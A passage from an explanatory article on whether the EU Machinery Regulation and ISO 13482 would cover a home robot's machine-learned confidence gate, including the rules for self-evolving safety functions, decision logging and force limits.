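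In the European Union, part of this role could fall to the bodies that assess products under Machinery Regulation 2023/1230, which is due to apply from 20 January 2027. The Regulation may not cover every home robot, because it excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's laws on low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot that does housework and connects to Wi-Fi could arguably be such an appliance, and under the radio law the maker can usually assess its safety without an outside body.

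If the Regulation does apply, whether the gate counts as a safety function depends largely on what the gate is for. The Regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure against a risk, and whose failure could increase that risk. A gate that the maker relies on to stop the robot from carrying a hot pan past a toddler almost certainly qualifies, while one that only prevents badly folded towels probably doesn't.

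The Regulation is stricter about safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". For these, the maker has to involve a notified body, an organisation designated by a national government to assess products. In its risk assessment, the maker has to consider how the behaviour might develop after sale. The robot must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. It must also record data on its safety-related decisions, and the maker has to keep that data for a year. The data would help an investigator after an accident, though keeping it may conflict with Weston's idea that owners can delete all raw data.

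The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A gate that refits its Platt curve to each household's results plausibly qualifies, because its decisions change after sale. It's less clear whether a network frozen before sale does, even though its confidence scores also come from machine learning. If frozen networks don't count, a gate that can't adapt to a difficult home might get less outside scrutiny than one that can.

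Changes to EU law in 2026 affect this analysis only if they change the household exclusion, the definition of a safety function or the rule on self-evolving systems. Delaying duties under the AI Act would not by itself delay the Machinery Regulation.

A maker could also design the robot so that its safety doesn't depend on the gate. Simple limits on force and speed, or a block on using the stove, could prevent serious harm even when the confidence score is wrong. This is good engineering, and an assessor can test a force limit much more easily than a learned score. The gate would then mainly affect how well the robot does its chores, and the notified body might have no reason to check its calibration or executed error.

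The main international safety standard for home robots is ISO 13482. Its 2014 edition covers personal-care robots, including mobile servant robots, and addresses hazards from incorrect autonomous decisions. It predates VLA models and doesn't give a procedure for calibrating their confidence. ISO has worked on a revision that extends the standard to service robots more broadly, so a maker that claims compliance should name the edition. The maker should also publish the gate's coverage and executed error for each kind of chore, because a family can't learn from a certificate of compliance how often the robot will be wrong when it acts alone.
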